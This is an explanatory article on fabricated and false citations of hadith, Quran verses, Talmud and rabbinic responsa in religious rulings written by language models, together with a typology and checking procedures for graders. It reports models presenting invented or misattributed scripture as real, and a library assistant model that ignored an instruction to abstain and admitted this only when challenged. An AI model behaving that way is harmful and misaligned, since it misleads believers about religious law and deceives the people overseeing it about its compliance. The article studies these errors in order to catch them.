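# Fabricated hadith, scriptural verses and jurist citations in religious rulings written by language models

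## What a citation does in an Islamic or Jewish ruling

When people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, about religious law, the answers often cite sources such as a verse of the Quran, a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, a page of the Talmud or the opinion of a medieval jurist. Some of these sources do not exist. Others are real but say something different from what the answer claims, or come from a different book or author. The term *false citation* covers all these errors, and a *fabricated citation* is one that refers to a text, passage or ruling that does not exist. Researchers have measured the problem mostly for Islamic sources, and the evidence for Jewish law is mainly case reports.

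In *Al-Kafi #1977*, a short ruling with eleven notes, human jurists use citations to support a rule, address contrary evidence and settle details. The ruling belongs to a numbered series of answers by the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, a Malaysian government body. A reader asked whether touching the hair of someone of the opposite sex cancels ablution, the washing that Muslims do before prayer. The office replies that skin contact between a man and his wife or any woman outside his close family cancels it, but contact with hair, nails or teeth does not. For the rule about skin, it cites Quran 5:6, which includes contact with women among the things after which a worshipper must purify himself. It then addresses a contrary report, in which the Prophet kissed one of his wives and went to pray without washing again. This is no. 86 in the collection of al-Tirmidhi, a ninth-century scholar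 who rejected it as evidence because one man in its chain of transmission had not heard it from the man he named. For the details, the office cites later jurists: al-Nawawi's *al-Majmu'*, volume 2, page 30, on contact through cloth, and the manual *Fath al-Mu'in*, page 62, on hair.

### The Islamic sources

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions on Islamic law, lists the main sources jurists draw on: the Quran, the Prophet's example as recorded in hadith, the consensus of scholars, and analogy.

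Writers cite the Quran by chapter (*sura*) and verse, so 5:6 is the sixth verse of the fifth sura. The text is short, a little over 6,000 verses, and printed copies agree closely, so a wrong verse number or an altered word is easy to show. But Muslims recognise several canonical readings, and their small differences in wording can matter in law. In *“Lemsü’n-nisâ”nın Abdeste Etkisi Konusundaki Fıkhî Tartışmalar*, a Turkish survey of the dispute about touching, Göç (2008) reports that some jurists thought a disagreement over whether the person touched must also wash came from two readings of the verb in 5:6.

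A hadith is a report of what the Prophet said, did or approved. It consists of the *isnad*, the chain of people who transmitted it, and the *matn*, the text itself. The House of Islam's *Sahih Muslim* prints one hadith with its full isnad. The chain runs from Muslim, the ninth-century compiler, back through Muhammad ibn Abd Allah ibn Numayr, Ibn Numayr's father, and Sa'id ibn Ubayd to Ali ibn Rabi'a, who heard al-Mughira, the governor of Kufa, say that he had heard it from the Prophet. The matn is a warning that lying about the Prophet is unlike lying about anyone else, and that whoever does it on purpose will take his seat in the Fire.

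Modern writers usually drop the chain of narrators and give the collection and a number, but numbering schemes vary. Another version of the same warning, *Sahih al-Bukhari 108*, has three references on Sunnah.com: 108 in the running count, Hadith 50 of Book 3, and a volume, book and number from an older English scheme that the site marks as deprecated.

Scholars also grade each hadith. A sound one (*sahih*) has an unbroken chain of upright and accurate transmitters, no hidden defect, and no conflict with better-attested reports. A fair one (*hasan*) meets the same conditions, except that some transmitter's accuracy falls short of the best. A weak one (*da'if*) has a gap in its chain or a transmitter whom critics fault. The lowest grade, *mawdu'*, is for a hadith that scholars judged to be forged, though books record it. English writers often call such a hadith "fabricated", so it can be confused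 with one that a language model has made up. A reader can look up a *mawdu'* hadith and the verdict on it, but a hadith made up by a model does not appear in the literature.

Scholars can grade the same report differently. IslamQA's *Is wudoo’ invalidated by touching a woman?*, an answer on a widely used fatwa site, cites the report of the kiss from another collection, Abu Dawud's (no. 179), and names Ibn Jarir and Ibn Abd al-Barr among the scholars who called it sound. A second IslamQA answer names Ahmad ibn Hanbal, al-Daraqutni and al-Nawawi among those who did not.

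Consensus (*ijma'*) is the agreement of qualified scholars on a point. It has no text of its own, so a careful writer names the scholar who reports the agreement. Such reports can contradict each other. *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* (Brown, 2021) gives an example from hadith study. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj claimed that the great critics all accepted the loose phrase "according to" between two transmitters, provided the two had lived at the same time and had probably met. Later scholars claimed that the critics had all required proof that the two had met.

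Analogy (*qiyas*) extends a known ruling to a similar case. In Göç's survey, the jurist Ibn Qudama compares a touch without desire to touching one's own close relative, reasoning that touch is not an impurity in itself and matters only where it may lead to one. A reader can check whether Ibn Qudama wrote this, but it is for jurists to judge whether the comparison is a good one.

Most everyday rulings rest more on earlier jurists than on a fresh reading of scripture. A *madhhab* is a school of Islamic law with its own authorities and methods, and the four large Sunni ones are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each has its standard books. Elmahjub and colleagues list al-Sarakhsi's *al-Mabsut* for the Hanafis, al-Shafi'i's *al-Umm* for the Shafi'is, and Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni* for the Hanbalis. The Shi'i schools have others, including al-Kulayni's collection *al-Kafi*, which is unrelated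 to the Malaysian series of the same title. Writers cite these works by volume and page, so a reader needs to know the edition to find the passage. The Malaysian office names the editor and publisher of its al-Tirmidhi but gives no edition for *al-Majmu'*.

A *fatwa*, such as the Malaysian answer, is a non-binding answer by a qualified jurist (*mufti*) to a question of Islamic law. Later writers cite a fatwa by its author or issuing body, and by its number if it has one.

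### The Jewish sources

*Halakha*, Jewish religious law, has a comparable series of sources, all of which bear on whether Jews may eat rice at Passover. The first is the Torah, the five books of Moses, which writers cite by book, chapter and verse. Exodus 12:15, for example, forbids leavened bread during the festival. The Mishnah, a collection of legal teachings that Rabbi Judah the Prince edited around 200 CE, lists the grains fit for unleavened bread at Pesachim 2:5, meaning chapter 2, paragraph 5 of its tractate on Passover.

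The Talmud is a much longer discussion built around the Mishnah. It exists in two versions, and writers cite the more authoritative one, the Babylonian, by tractate and folio. Pesachim 35a is the front of leaf 35, and 35b is the back. Printers have kept this pagination since the sixteenth century, so the same reference works in almost any edition. On 35a the rabbis reason that rice cannot become leaven, because it spoils instead of rising as wheat does.

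Codes set out the results of such discussions in order. The best known is Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Aruch*, first printed in 1565. It has four parts, and a citation gives the part, the chapter and the paragraph. Karo allows cooked rice at Passover (Orach Chayim 453:1). Printed editions include, within Karo's text, Moses Isserles's notes for Ashkenazi Jews (those of central and eastern Europe), and his note on this paragraph records that their custom forbids the rice.

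Questions that the codes do not settle go to a *posek*, a rabbi who decides matters of halakha. His written answer is a *responsum*, which writers cite by book, part and number. For example, *Igrot Moshe*, Orach Chayim, part 3, no. 63 is a responsum by Moshe Feinstein, a leading posek in twentieth-century New York. It considers whether the Passover custom of avoiding legumes applies to peanuts, a crop unknown to the medieval Europeans who began the custom. Responsa fill thousands of volumes, and few readers have more than a fraction of them at hand.

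### Authority and legitimate disagreement

A citation lets another scholar check whether the passage exists and judge whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Jewish tradition also values naming one's source for its own sake. According to Avot 6:6, whoever reports a saying in the name of the person who said it brings redemption to the world.

From the citations a reader also learns whose law he is getting. Someone who sees *al-Majmu'* in the notes knows that the answer is a Shafi'i one. A Hanafi would look for *al-Mabsut*, and would expect a different answer. Göç sets out how the four Sunni schools rule on the question that the Malaysian office faced:

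| School | Does touching a woman cancel a man's ablution? | Does touching her hair? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | No, even with desire, short of intimate contact between unclothed bodies | No |
| Maliki | Only if he feels or seeks pleasure | Yes, if with desire |
| Hanbali (best-known view) | Only with desire, and skin to skin | No |
| Shafi'i | Yes, skin to skin, with or without desire | No, though a minority in the school says yes |

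All four Sunni schools start from the same verse when they rule on whether touching a woman breaks ablution. *Does touching a woman invalidate ablution?*, from Questions on Islam, explains that Hanafis follow Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet and an early commentator on the Quran, in taking "touching" to mean sexual intercourse. Shafi'is take the word literally. A hadith in Muslim's collection complicates the literal reading: Aisha, the Prophet's wife, felt for him in the dark and touched his feet while he was prostrate in prayer, and he went on praying. Some Shafi'is reply that there may have been cloth between them, which the later jurist al-Shawkani, whom IslamQA quotes, found far-fetched. Both sides accept that the hadith is in Muslim's collection, but they disagree about what it implies.

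Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that schools with different methods can reach different but equally valid rulings from the same texts, so an examiner has to judge an answer by the standards of the school it follows. A Hanafi examiner would reject the Malaysian answer's rule about skin but could still find every citation accurate. It is a question of fact whether al-Tirmidhi's no. 86 contains the report of the kiss, and the answer is the same for a Hanafi, a Shafi'i and a reader who belongs to no school.

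It can be harder to determine whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for. Anyone can see the mismatch when a ruling on divorce cites a passage about fasting. But Quran 5:6 supports the Malaysian rule only on the Shafi'i reading of one verb, and an examiner who marked that citation as false would be treating a school of law's interpretation as an error.

### How hadith scholars came to detect forgery

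Muslim scholars have dealt with invented sources for more than a thousand years. In Brown's account, forgery began during the civil war between Ali, the fourth caliph, and his rival Mu'awiya, when partisans on each side attributed political slogans to the Prophet. It grew after 711, when the last major Companion died and hardly anyone who had known the Prophet remained to contradict a false report from memory. Sects, dynasties and law schools forged hadith to support their positions, and street storytellers did so to draw crowds. Some revered ascetics forged them to make people more devout, and one early jurist admitted that when he and his colleagues reached an opinion by reasoning, "we made it into a hadith".

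Forgers often kept a hadith's text and forged its chain of transmission, which Brown thinks was arguably more common than forging the text. For example, the theologian Amr ibn Ubayd wanted to use a well-known, authentic hadith in debate but had no chain of his own for it, so he invented one through his teacher.

In response, critics developed a method with three tests, which was fully formed by the middle of the eighth century. First, they demanded an isnad, because without one, as the scholar Ibn al-Mubarak put it, "whoever wanted could say whatever they wanted". Second, they examined the transmitters it named. They checked whether each man had met the one he quoted, whether the dates and places of their lives allowed it, and whether the teacher's other students passed on the same reports. A transmitter lost credibility if he kept attributing material to a famous teacher that no fellow student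 recognised. Third, they looked for corroboration of the report by working backwards through each link to see whether anyone else had transmitted it or something similar.

In the second test, transmitters' accuracy counted for more than their beliefs, and Sunni critics accepted Shi'i transmitters whose reports proved accurate. Su (2025) argues that al-Juzjani, who wrote the earliest book devoted to rating transmitters, may have been the only critic who systematically considered whether they held correct doctrine. Critics also judged whether a report's content made sense. In a separate article, Brown compares the early books on transmitters with later books of forged hadith and concludes that the early critics often rejected a report for its content but described the problem as a fault in its chain of transmission.

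These are the judgments of Muslim scholars, and many modern historians trust the chains of transmission less. By the late 1100s the age of compilation was over, and scholars treated any newly circulating hadith that no existing book recorded as a forgery. This rule is the most useful one for checking a citation, because a hadith that appears in no collection fails by the tradition's own standard, even if it reads convincingly.

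The warning about lies is, by Brown's count of the sources, the most widely transmitted hadith, and scholars credit between sixty and a hundred Companions with it. Anas, the Companion who transmits it in al-Bukhari's version, says that it kept him from narrating more than he did. According to IslamContent, a site that explains hadith for general readers, this lie is singled out because it does serious harm in religious and worldly affairs. Hadith are a source of law, so an invented one can create a duty or a prohibition that believers take to be the Prophet's. The warning concerns deliberate lies, and a program does not intend to deceive. Yılmaz (2025), in *The Problem of Hadith Fabrication with Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describes GPT-4o's output as an unintentional form of fabrication. The OpenAI model imitated isnad and matn without any of the classical checks.

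### How a language model is made

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers run an enormous amount of text from websites, books and other collections through it, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of these predictions, the model can continue almost any text in a fitting style, including a fatwa or a responsum. It writes answers the same way, one token at a time. Developers then adjust it to answer questions as people would like, largely through *preference training*. Raters score several answers to the same question or pick the best, and developers change the model's numbers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Because nobody can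 read millions of answers, developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' scores, and use it for most of the grading. For questions about religious law, they may hire *expert raters*, people trained in that law, to supply the scores.

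## Recognising the kinds of false citation in documented cases

A grader who finds a fault in a citation has to say what kind of fault it is, because an invented book and a misquoted verse need different checks and do different harm. Published cases are useful for identifying the forms that false citations take, but they are poor evidence of how common each form is, since people tend to publish the answers that shocked them and forget the accurate ones. One of the testers discussed below kept asking until errors appeared, and another asked outright for an invented hadith. Estimating rates requires larger tests with a fixed set of questions.

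### Six kinds of fault

The examples in the last column are made up for illustration.

| Kind | What the grader finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent work | There is no such book, or the named author never wrote it | A treatise on ablution that al-Nawawi did not write |
| Nonexistent passage | The work is real, but the place or the text is not in it | Pesachim 200a, in a tractate that ends at folio 121 |
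| Unsupporting citation | The passage is real and in the right place, but does not say what the answer needs | Pesachim 35a, on grain and leaven, cited for a rule about divorce |
| Misattribution | The text or opinion is real but belongs to another place, book, person or school | The Shafi'i rule on touching, credited to the Hanafis |
| Altered wording | The text is recognisable, but words differ from the original | Karo's permission for cooked rice, quoted with an added "not" |
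| False grade or chain | The hadith is real, but the answer gives it a grade or transmitters that it does not have | Al-Tirmidhi's no. 86, with the claim that al-Tirmidhi graded it sound |

A citation is fabricated if the work or passage it cites does not exist. The other kinds of false citation involve a real book or verse, which a quick search will find, so the grader has to read further to find the fault. One citation can have two faults, such as a misquoted verse under the wrong number, and the grader should record both.

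Scholars can disagree about a hadith's authenticity, so a grader has to check whose judgement an answer cites. An answer stating that Ibn Abd al-Barr called the report of the kiss sound is accurate, even if the grader's own teachers side with al-Tirmidhi, who rejected it.

### Three authorities on a Purim meal

The best-described Jewish case comes from Yisroel Reisman, a Brooklyn rabbi and rosh yeshiva (head of a Talmudic academy) at Torah Vodaath. In a Purim talk reported in 2025, he told of a congregant who came to ask him whether one may serve dairy food at the Purim feast, where many Jews eat meat. The congregant then decided he no longer needed to ask, because his son had put the question to an AI. According to The Yeshiva World's *Rav Yisroel Reisman’s Purim Shmuess Highlights the Dangers of AI in Halacha*, the AI's answer relied on three leading poskim (authorities on Jewish law),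 and Reisman looked up its citations.

The first citation, to Moshe Feinstein's *Igrot Moshe*, Orach Chayim, part 4, no. 64, is unsupporting. The author, book and responsum are all real, but Reisman found that the responsum discusses the use of electricity on the Sabbath.

The second was to a responsum by Yosef Eliyahu Henkin in a book called *Eidah HaChareidis*. Henkin was an eminent posek, but he never wrote a book by that name, so the citation is to a nonexistent work. The title is also the name of a rabbinical organisation in Jerusalem, so it may sound familiar to an Orthodox reader. The citation would be a misattribution if another author had given the ruling in a book with that title, but nothing in Reisman's account suggests this.

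The third was to Shlomo Zalman Auerbach's *Minchat Shlomo*, which exists. The responsum is about barriers between the skin and the water during ritual immersion, so this too is an unsupporting citation.

The Yeshiva World describes the three sources as "completely fabricated", but only the Henkin citation is fabricated in the sense used here. A rater who checked only whether the books exist would have passed two of the three citations. A rater who also checked that *Igrot Moshe* has a responsum with that number would still have passed the Feinstein citation, because finding its fault requires reading the responsum.

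Reisman's check shows that Feinstein did not discuss dairy at Purim in the responsum the AI cited, but not whether he discussed it elsewhere. The AI may have cited the wrong responsum for a real opinion, or it may have invented the opinion and attributed it to a real responsum. A grader who cannot search all of Feinstein's work should mark the citation as unsupporting and treat the opinion as unverified.

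The account is second-hand. A son asked the AI, his father told the rabbi, the rabbi told an audience, and a news site wrote it up. The site does not name the model or quote the son's question. It also does not say whether the AI allowed the dairy meal, so the case does not show whether the ruling was right.

Under the report, an anonymous reader posted an answer to the same question from another product, Perplexity Pro, which searches the web before it writes. The answer lists fifteen web pages and quotes several of them, so a reader can trace most claims to a page. But in one place it says that Maimonides and the *Shulchan Aruch* require meat at the Purim meal, and in another it quotes a page saying that the *Shulchan Aruch* does not cite this requirement. The answer adds that this applies to some of the sections on Purim. One of the two web pages may have misattributed the rule, or they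 may be referring to different chapters. A reader would have to check the *Shulchan Aruch* itself to find out.

### Quran verses from Gemini and ChatGPT-4o

WS-DL's *Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran* (2025), a two-part post on a research group's blog, includes both the prompts given to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and their answers, so anyone can check the classification.

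In a 2023 experiment, Ali-Reza Bhojani and Marcus Schwarting asked ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard (now Gemini) what the Quran says about misinformation, and collected twenty answers, some in Arabic. Eighteen contained at least one mistake in referring to the Quran. Some quoted real verses that were irrelevant to the question, and some gave text that is not in the Quran. When the models quoted 17:81 ("the truth has come and falsehood has vanished"), they put the word for "truth" before its verb instead of after it.

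WS-DL repeated the 2023 questions on the newer models and found no errors. Gemini's citations were still correct after more than five attempts. WS-DL then changed the request to "Give me Quran verses in Arabic about falsehood" and asked for more verses after each answer. Gemini soon gave false citations, and ChatGPT-4o did too when tested the same way in January 2025.

| Model | Reference given | Text under it | Kind |
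|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2:116 | Ungrammatical Arabic that is not in the Quran | Nonexistent passage |
| Gemini | 4:25 | A rule on punishing adultery, not in the Quran in this form | Nonexistent passage, or altered wording of 4:15–16 |
| Gemini | 23:1–3 | The real verses, which describe successful believers | Unsupporting citation |
| ChatGPT-4o | 58:14–15 | The real text of 63:4 | Misattribution |
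| ChatGPT-4o | 5:41 | A phrase from 5:42 with one word changed | Misattribution and altered wording |
| ChatGPT-4o | 18:15 | A phrase from that verse without its first letter | Altered wording |

The text that Gemini gave as 2:116 is roughly about a person who sells himself to wrongdoing to mislead others from God's path. The real 2:116 rejects the claim that God has offspring. The invented text opens with the same words as another verse, 2:207, and then diverges from it. Gemini produced the invented text twice in a row, but its responses to later repetitions of the prompt contained no fabrication.

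Gemini's text under 4:25 is the most dangerous of the six for someone who wants a ruling, because it reads like law. It calls for four witnesses against men who commit adultery, and for keeping the offenders at home until God grants them repentance. The real 4:25 is about marrying enslaved women who are believers. WS-DL describes Gemini's text as a mixture of words from the Quran and elsewhere, but much of it follows 4:15–16. Those verses also call for four witnesses, but they begin with women who commit indecency, and confine them until they die or God gives them another way.

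A borderline text counts as altered wording if the grader can name one source passage and list the changes, and as a nonexistent passage if it only sounds like scripture. The text under 2:116 is clearly a nonexistent passage, but the text under 4:25 could be classed as either.

Graders will also disagree about which citations count as unsupporting. WS-DL says 23:1–3 has nothing to do with falsehood. Gemini cited the verses because they praise people who turn away from idle talk, and a lenient grader might accept that. In a similar case, ChatGPT-4o quoted part of 2:191, "fitna is worse than killing", and explained *fitna* as spreading corruption and falsehood. The quotation is accurate, and WS-DL does not mark it as an error. But the verse is about fighting, and commentators usually take *fitna* there to mean persecution or idolatry. *The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) notes that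 *fitna* can mean temptation, trial, sedition or civil unrest, depending on the context. A grader who knows only the quoted phrase cannot judge whether it supports the claim.

ChatGPT-4o's mistakes were smaller than Gemini's, but WS-DL considers them worse because a reader who has not memorised the Quran could easily take the text for the real thing. In the phrase from 5:42, ChatGPT-4o changed "listeners to falsehood" to "they listen to falsehood", which breaks the grammar of the sentence. The author noticed this from memory. In the phrase from 18:15, it left out the letter *fa*, meaning "so". The omission does not change the sense, but the author counts it as an error because Muslims hold that the Arabic wording itself is the word of God. The author found it only by comparing every word of every answer with a copy of the Quran.

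The author marks as wrong three of the thirty-five citations in the ChatGPT-4o lists that the post prints after the opening question. This is too little evidence for an error rate, because one person asked about two closely related topics in a few sittings. Both models did well on the questions from 2023 but failed on close variants of them, so testing models with questions that are already public may overstate their accuracy. When the author repeated the request for which ChatGPT-4o had given verse 63:4 the wrong number, it cited the verse correctly.

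### An invented hadith with a famous chain

A model can imitate a hadith's chain of transmission (isnad) as well as its text. In *Yapay Zekâ ile Hadis Uydurma Problemi*, the Turkish text of the article on GPT-4o mentioned earlier, Yılmaz (2025) asked the model to produce a hadith with its isnad, explain how it would do so, and then give an example. GPT-4o produced this saying: "Whoever fills his heart with mercy, God fills the sky with light for him." The chain runs from Abd Allah ibn Yusuf through Malik, Nafi' and Ibn Umar to the Prophet.

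The saying is in no hadith collection, so this is a nonexistent passage. But all four men are real, and readers of hadith often meet this chain, which some classical scholars ranked as the soundest of all. In the article's English summary, Yılmaz describes the model's chains as historically impossible, but the one he prints is possible. A critic who checked whether each man could have met the next would find nothing wrong. Someone would discover the forgery only by searching the collections for the text.

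The theologian Amr ibn Ubayd's forgery was the reverse, an invented chain on an authentic text, and would count as a false chain.

Yılmaz used one model, prints one example and does not count how many hadith the model produced. Because he asked it to invent a hadith, the experiment shows that GPT-4o could write a convincing false one in 2025, but not how often it would do so for someone who wanted a real one. He also asked the model whether a sincere question might lead it to pass on a hadith that no source contains, and it answered that this could happen. This answer is weak evidence, because a model writes about its own workings as it writes about anything else, by continuing text plausibly. Yılmaz himself warns against treating these replies as authoritative.

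He also cites a case where the request was apparently sincere. A Reddit user reported asking a model to collect verses from the Quran and getting "Indeed, those who corrupt are the corrupters". No verse has this wording, though 2:12, which says that certain people are the corrupters but do not perceive it, comes close. The post is anonymous and, like the Purim story, is evidence only that someone noticed an error.

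### Tracing and grading real hadith

In hadith study, *takhrij* means tracing a report to the collections that contain it and examining its chains of transmission. Ghifari (2025), in *Validitas Data Hadis dalam Praktik Takhrij Hadis Menggunakan ChatGPT*, tried ChatGPT on this task and analysed the content of its answers. ChatGPT could quickly name the collections and present the Arabic text of reports, and it often graded them sound or fair. But it did not trace every route of transmission, assess the narrators, or detect anomalies and hidden defects.

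ChatGPT graded hadith without examining the chains and narrators on which a grade rests, so at best it was repeating some scholar's verdict. A grader should therefore check whose verdict it is. If the answer names a scholar, the grader can look up his verdict, and the grade is false if the two differ. If the answer gives only "sahih", the grade is unverified, even if it matches the common view.

Aqil (2026), in *Bias and Hallucination of Artificial Intelligence in Hadith Studies*, compared answers from ChatGPT and Gemini and reports bias and invented content in both. He recommends using such programs only as a sparring partner and checking their output with scholars and against the primary texts. The published summaries of Ghifari's and Aqil's studies, which omit model versions, prompts and numbers of hadith, support the general point that these programs are unreliable at tracing hadith but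 give little evidence of which faults are most common.

The evidence for false chains is also indirect. El Ganadi lists invented isnads among the recurring faults of models that work with classical commentaries on the Quran, where the commentator sets out several reports and names who transmitted each one. She adds that models credit interpretations to the wrong people and merge competing reports into one smooth story. A merged story is hard to classify because every detail in it may come from a real report, but no single transmitter told all of it. An answer that credits the whole story to one transmitter misattributes the parts that came from others.

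### Related errors in a library catalogue

El Ganadi's own evidence comes from Digital Maktaba, a project building an AI-assisted digital library around the Arabic-script holdings of the Giorgio La Pira Library in Palermo. The project's programs were mostly sorting books and passages into subjects, so the six kinds of false citation apply only by analogy, though the errors look similar.

In one trial, the team used ChatGPT to sort Islamic texts into categories. When they said the collection was in several languages, it created the headings "Sīrah in Arabic", "Sīrah in Persian" and "Sīrah in Azerbaijani". *Sira* is the biography of the Prophet, and Islamic bibliography does not divide it by language. These invented headings resemble citations of works that do not exist. ChatGPT also classified material on *jihad* mainly by the word's military sense and neglected its sense of inner spiritual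 struggle.

In a more controlled trial, models had to choose a subject from a fixed list in Arabic and English. One model received an excerpt that mentions Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali, three of the first four caliphs, and filed it under Christians living in Muslim lands. Another answered partly in Chinese and added a subheading that was not on the list.

In a third trial in 2024, the team adapted GPT-4 into a library assistant called Amin al-Maktaba. They gave it a curated set of sources and told it to answer "I don't know" when it lacked the information. It frequently made up an answer anyway, and acknowledged breaking the instruction only after a user pointed this out. This is the most relevant of the three trials for grading because it shows that an instruction to abstain does not by itself stop a model from inventing answers.

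El Ganadi presents these cases as a typology and gives no error rates. She includes fabricated hadith reports among the project's errors but does not print one, so a reader cannot tell whether the text, the chain or the reference was wrong. Catalogue errors can also spread, because a scholar who later checks a citation against the catalogue may trust an incorrect entry. This is one reason El Ganadi wants experts to review every stage.

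### What a grader should not count as a false citation

When a model quotes a *mawdu'* hadith, which books record as forged, the right mark depends on what the answer claims for it.

Ibn al-Jawzi included the saying "Seek knowledge, even in China" in his twelfth-century book of forged hadith. An answer that quotes the saying and reports his verdict cites it accurately. Placing it in al-Bukhari's collection is a misattribution, and stating that Ibn al-Jawzi accepted it is a false grade. An answer that quotes the saying without a grade omits something the reader needs, and someone evaluating the answer may well take off marks for that, but the model did not make the saying up.

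Old copying errors, which hadith scholars call *tashif*, need the same care. They arise when a reader mistakes one word for another that looks or sounds like it. Aris (2025) collects several in *Penilaian terhadap Kebolehgantungan kepada ChatGPT dalam Memahami Taṣḥīf Riwayat Hadith*. A hadith in Muslim's collection promises a great reward to anyone who fasts Ramadan and then six days of the following month. Abu Bakr al-Suli misread the word for "six" as a similar-looking word, so in his version a person need only fast "a little" more.

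In another example, confusion between two words affected worship. The Prophet used to pray facing a short spear (*'anaza*), which marked off the space in front of him. Changing one vowel makes the word mean "goat". A tenth-century scholar who spent a feast day in Yemen found a goat tied beside the prayer niche, and the people there explained that the Prophet had prayed towards one.

A model that writes "a little" in the hadith about fasting may have picked up a centuries-old misreading. The fault is still altered wording if the answer presents it as Muslim's text, but there is no fault if the answer mentions it as a known misreading. A grader should not expect a chatbot to identify such misreadings. When Aris questioned ChatGPT about *tashif*, it could explain the term in general, but its analysis of hadith that contain misread words was limited.

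A ruling can also be wrong, or at least open to dispute, when its sources are sound. For example, *AI and Jewish Law* (Broyde, 2025) describes how Broyde, a law professor and rabbi, asked ChatGPT 4.0 whether a *kohen*, a descendant of the ancient priests, who is in a same-sex marriage may give the priestly blessing in synagogue. He chose the question because almost nobody had written about it. He first uploaded passages from several codes and had the model translate them, so it did not have to find its main sources itself.

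The first answer concluded that such a man may technically still be allowed to give the blessing. The second was similar but more cautious, and the third found no definitive answer in the sources. When Broyde asked for a longer essay, the model wrote that many authorities would probably regard the man as ineligible. Broyde himself thinks the law permits it, and he was surprised by how well the model had done. Many Orthodox rabbis might reject his conclusion, but that would be a dispute about how to apply the passages. A grader who disagrees with the ruling should record that disagreement separately from the assessment of the citations.

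The citations still need checking. One answer cites paragraph 128:57 of the *Aruch HaShulchan*, a nineteenth-century code, for the view that even grave sins generally do not disqualify a priest. Another cites the same paragraph for the view that sins specific to priests can disqualify him. The paragraph may support both statements, but a grader would have to read it to know. The longer essay sets out conflicting legal opinions but credits them only to "some interpretations" or "another opinion", without naming a book or a posek. A grader cannot mark these phrases as false citations because there is nothing to look up.

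## Checking a verse, a hadith, a Talmudic passage and a jurist's ruling

A grader can put the same five questions to any citation:

1. Does the work exist?
2. Does it contain the place cited?
3. Does the wording match?
4. Do the words really come from the person or book credited with them?
5. Does the passage support the claim?

If the text isn't at the cited location, the grader should still search for it elsewhere, to tell a misattribution from a fabrication. If the search is inconclusive, the grader marks the citation as unverified, a separate verdict from accurate or false. This hardly ever happens with the Quran but is common with the rulings of modern jurists. The procedures below are ordered from the easiest source to check to the hardest.

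Many answers cite sources too vaguely for a grader to check easily. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), which evaluated chatbot answers about the Quran, hadith and Islamic law, found that chatbots often wrote "Reported in Sahih al-Bukhari" without saying which report, or credited an opinion to "scholars" without naming a person or a school. The paper calls this a form of citation hallucination but accepts that such statements may be true. If an answer names a collection, the grader can at least search it for the text.

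### A Quran verse

Most printed Qurans and websites follow the count of the early scholars of Kufa, which gives 6,236 verses. Copies printed in North and West Africa often follow a count from Medina, which divides nearly the same text differently. For example, the second sura opens with three separate letters, *alif*, *lam* and *mim*. The Kufan count treats these letters as a verse of their own, so the sentence after them is 2:2 in a Kufan copy and 2:1 in a Medinan one. Older European scholarship often uses the numbering of Gustav Flügel's 1834 edition, which can differ by several verses. A grader who finds the wrong text at a reference should therefore read a few verses on either side.

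The grader has to compare the wording with the Arabic word by word. Some differences are harmless, such as modern spelling in place of the traditional spelling of printed Qurans. Others come from the canonical readings. In 5:6, the verse on ablution, some readings give "your feet" a vowel that makes it an object of "wash", while others use one that joins it to "wipe". Jurists have argued from this vowel about how to clean the feet. A grader who checks only the most common reading, Hafs, would wrongly mark the other as a misquotation. If an answer quotes the Quran in English without naming a translation, the grader can check only the meaning against the Arabic.

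To check attribution, the grader has to identify who is speaking. "I am your lord most high" is in the Quran (79:24), but Pharaoh says it. Some sayings in God's voice are not in the Quran. The report that God said "My mercy prevails over My wrath" is a hadith, recorded by al-Bukhari and Muslim, so an answer that quotes it as a verse misattributes a real text.

A failed search is strong evidence here because the Quran is a short, closed text. If the words are in no canonical reading and in no hadith, the passage is fabricated. Checking whether a real verse supports the claim takes longer. The grader should read the surrounding verses and at least one commentary, because an accurately quoted phrase can mean something else in context, as *fitna* in 2:191 showed.

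### A Talmudic passage

The Babylonian Talmud is far longer than the Quran, but its fixed folios make a passage quick to find. Sefaria, a free online library, has the whole text with an English translation. Berakhot, like almost every tractate, starts on folio 2a, so a reader can tell that a citation to Berakhot 1a is false without looking it up.

The Jerusalem Talmud has tractates with the same names as the Babylonian Talmud, but writers cite it by chapter and paragraph, as they do the Mishnah. "Pesachim 2:5" could therefore refer to the Mishnah or the Jerusalem Talmud. Printed pages of the Babylonian Talmud also carry medieval commentaries in the margins, chiefly those of Rashi and the Tosafists, which writers cite by the same folio. A grader who cannot find a quotation in the main text should check the margins too. Small differences in wording may come from differences between manuscripts,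 or from censors who altered passages about other religions.

Checking whether a Talmudic passage supports the claim is usually the hardest step, because the Talmud records arguments, including the losing side. Pesachim 35a reports Yohanan ben Nuri's view that rice is a kind of grain and that eating it leavened at Passover brings a severe divine punishment. The discussion sets this view aside, and much later, at 114b, Rav Ashi infers from another rabbi's practice that nobody takes it into account. An answer could quote Yohanan ben Nuri accurately, with the right folio, as proof that the Talmud forbids rice. The grader would find the error only by reading the rest of the argument or checking how the codes of Jewish law ruled.

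The codes are easier to search, but a single passage can contain rulings by two jurists. In the *Shulchan Aruch*, Isserles's notes appear within Karo's text, so an answer that cites Orach Chayim 453:1 to show that Karo forbids rice at Passover mistakes Isserles's ruling for Karo's.

### A hadith

A grader should search for a hadith by its text, because the number is the least reliable part of the reference. Even the total for al-Bukhari's *Sahih* varies, with 7,563 in a common printed count and 7,008 on a website that researchers used for one of the datasets below. It works best to search for three or four distinctive Arabic words on Sunnah.com, on the Saudi site Dorar, or in Shamela, a large digital library of classical Arabic books.

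A compiler's name may not identify the book. "Reported by al-Bukhari" normally means the *Sahih*, but he also compiled *al-Adab al-Mufrad*, a book on manners, without applying the same strict conditions. A hadith attributed to him that is missing from the *Sahih* may be in that book.

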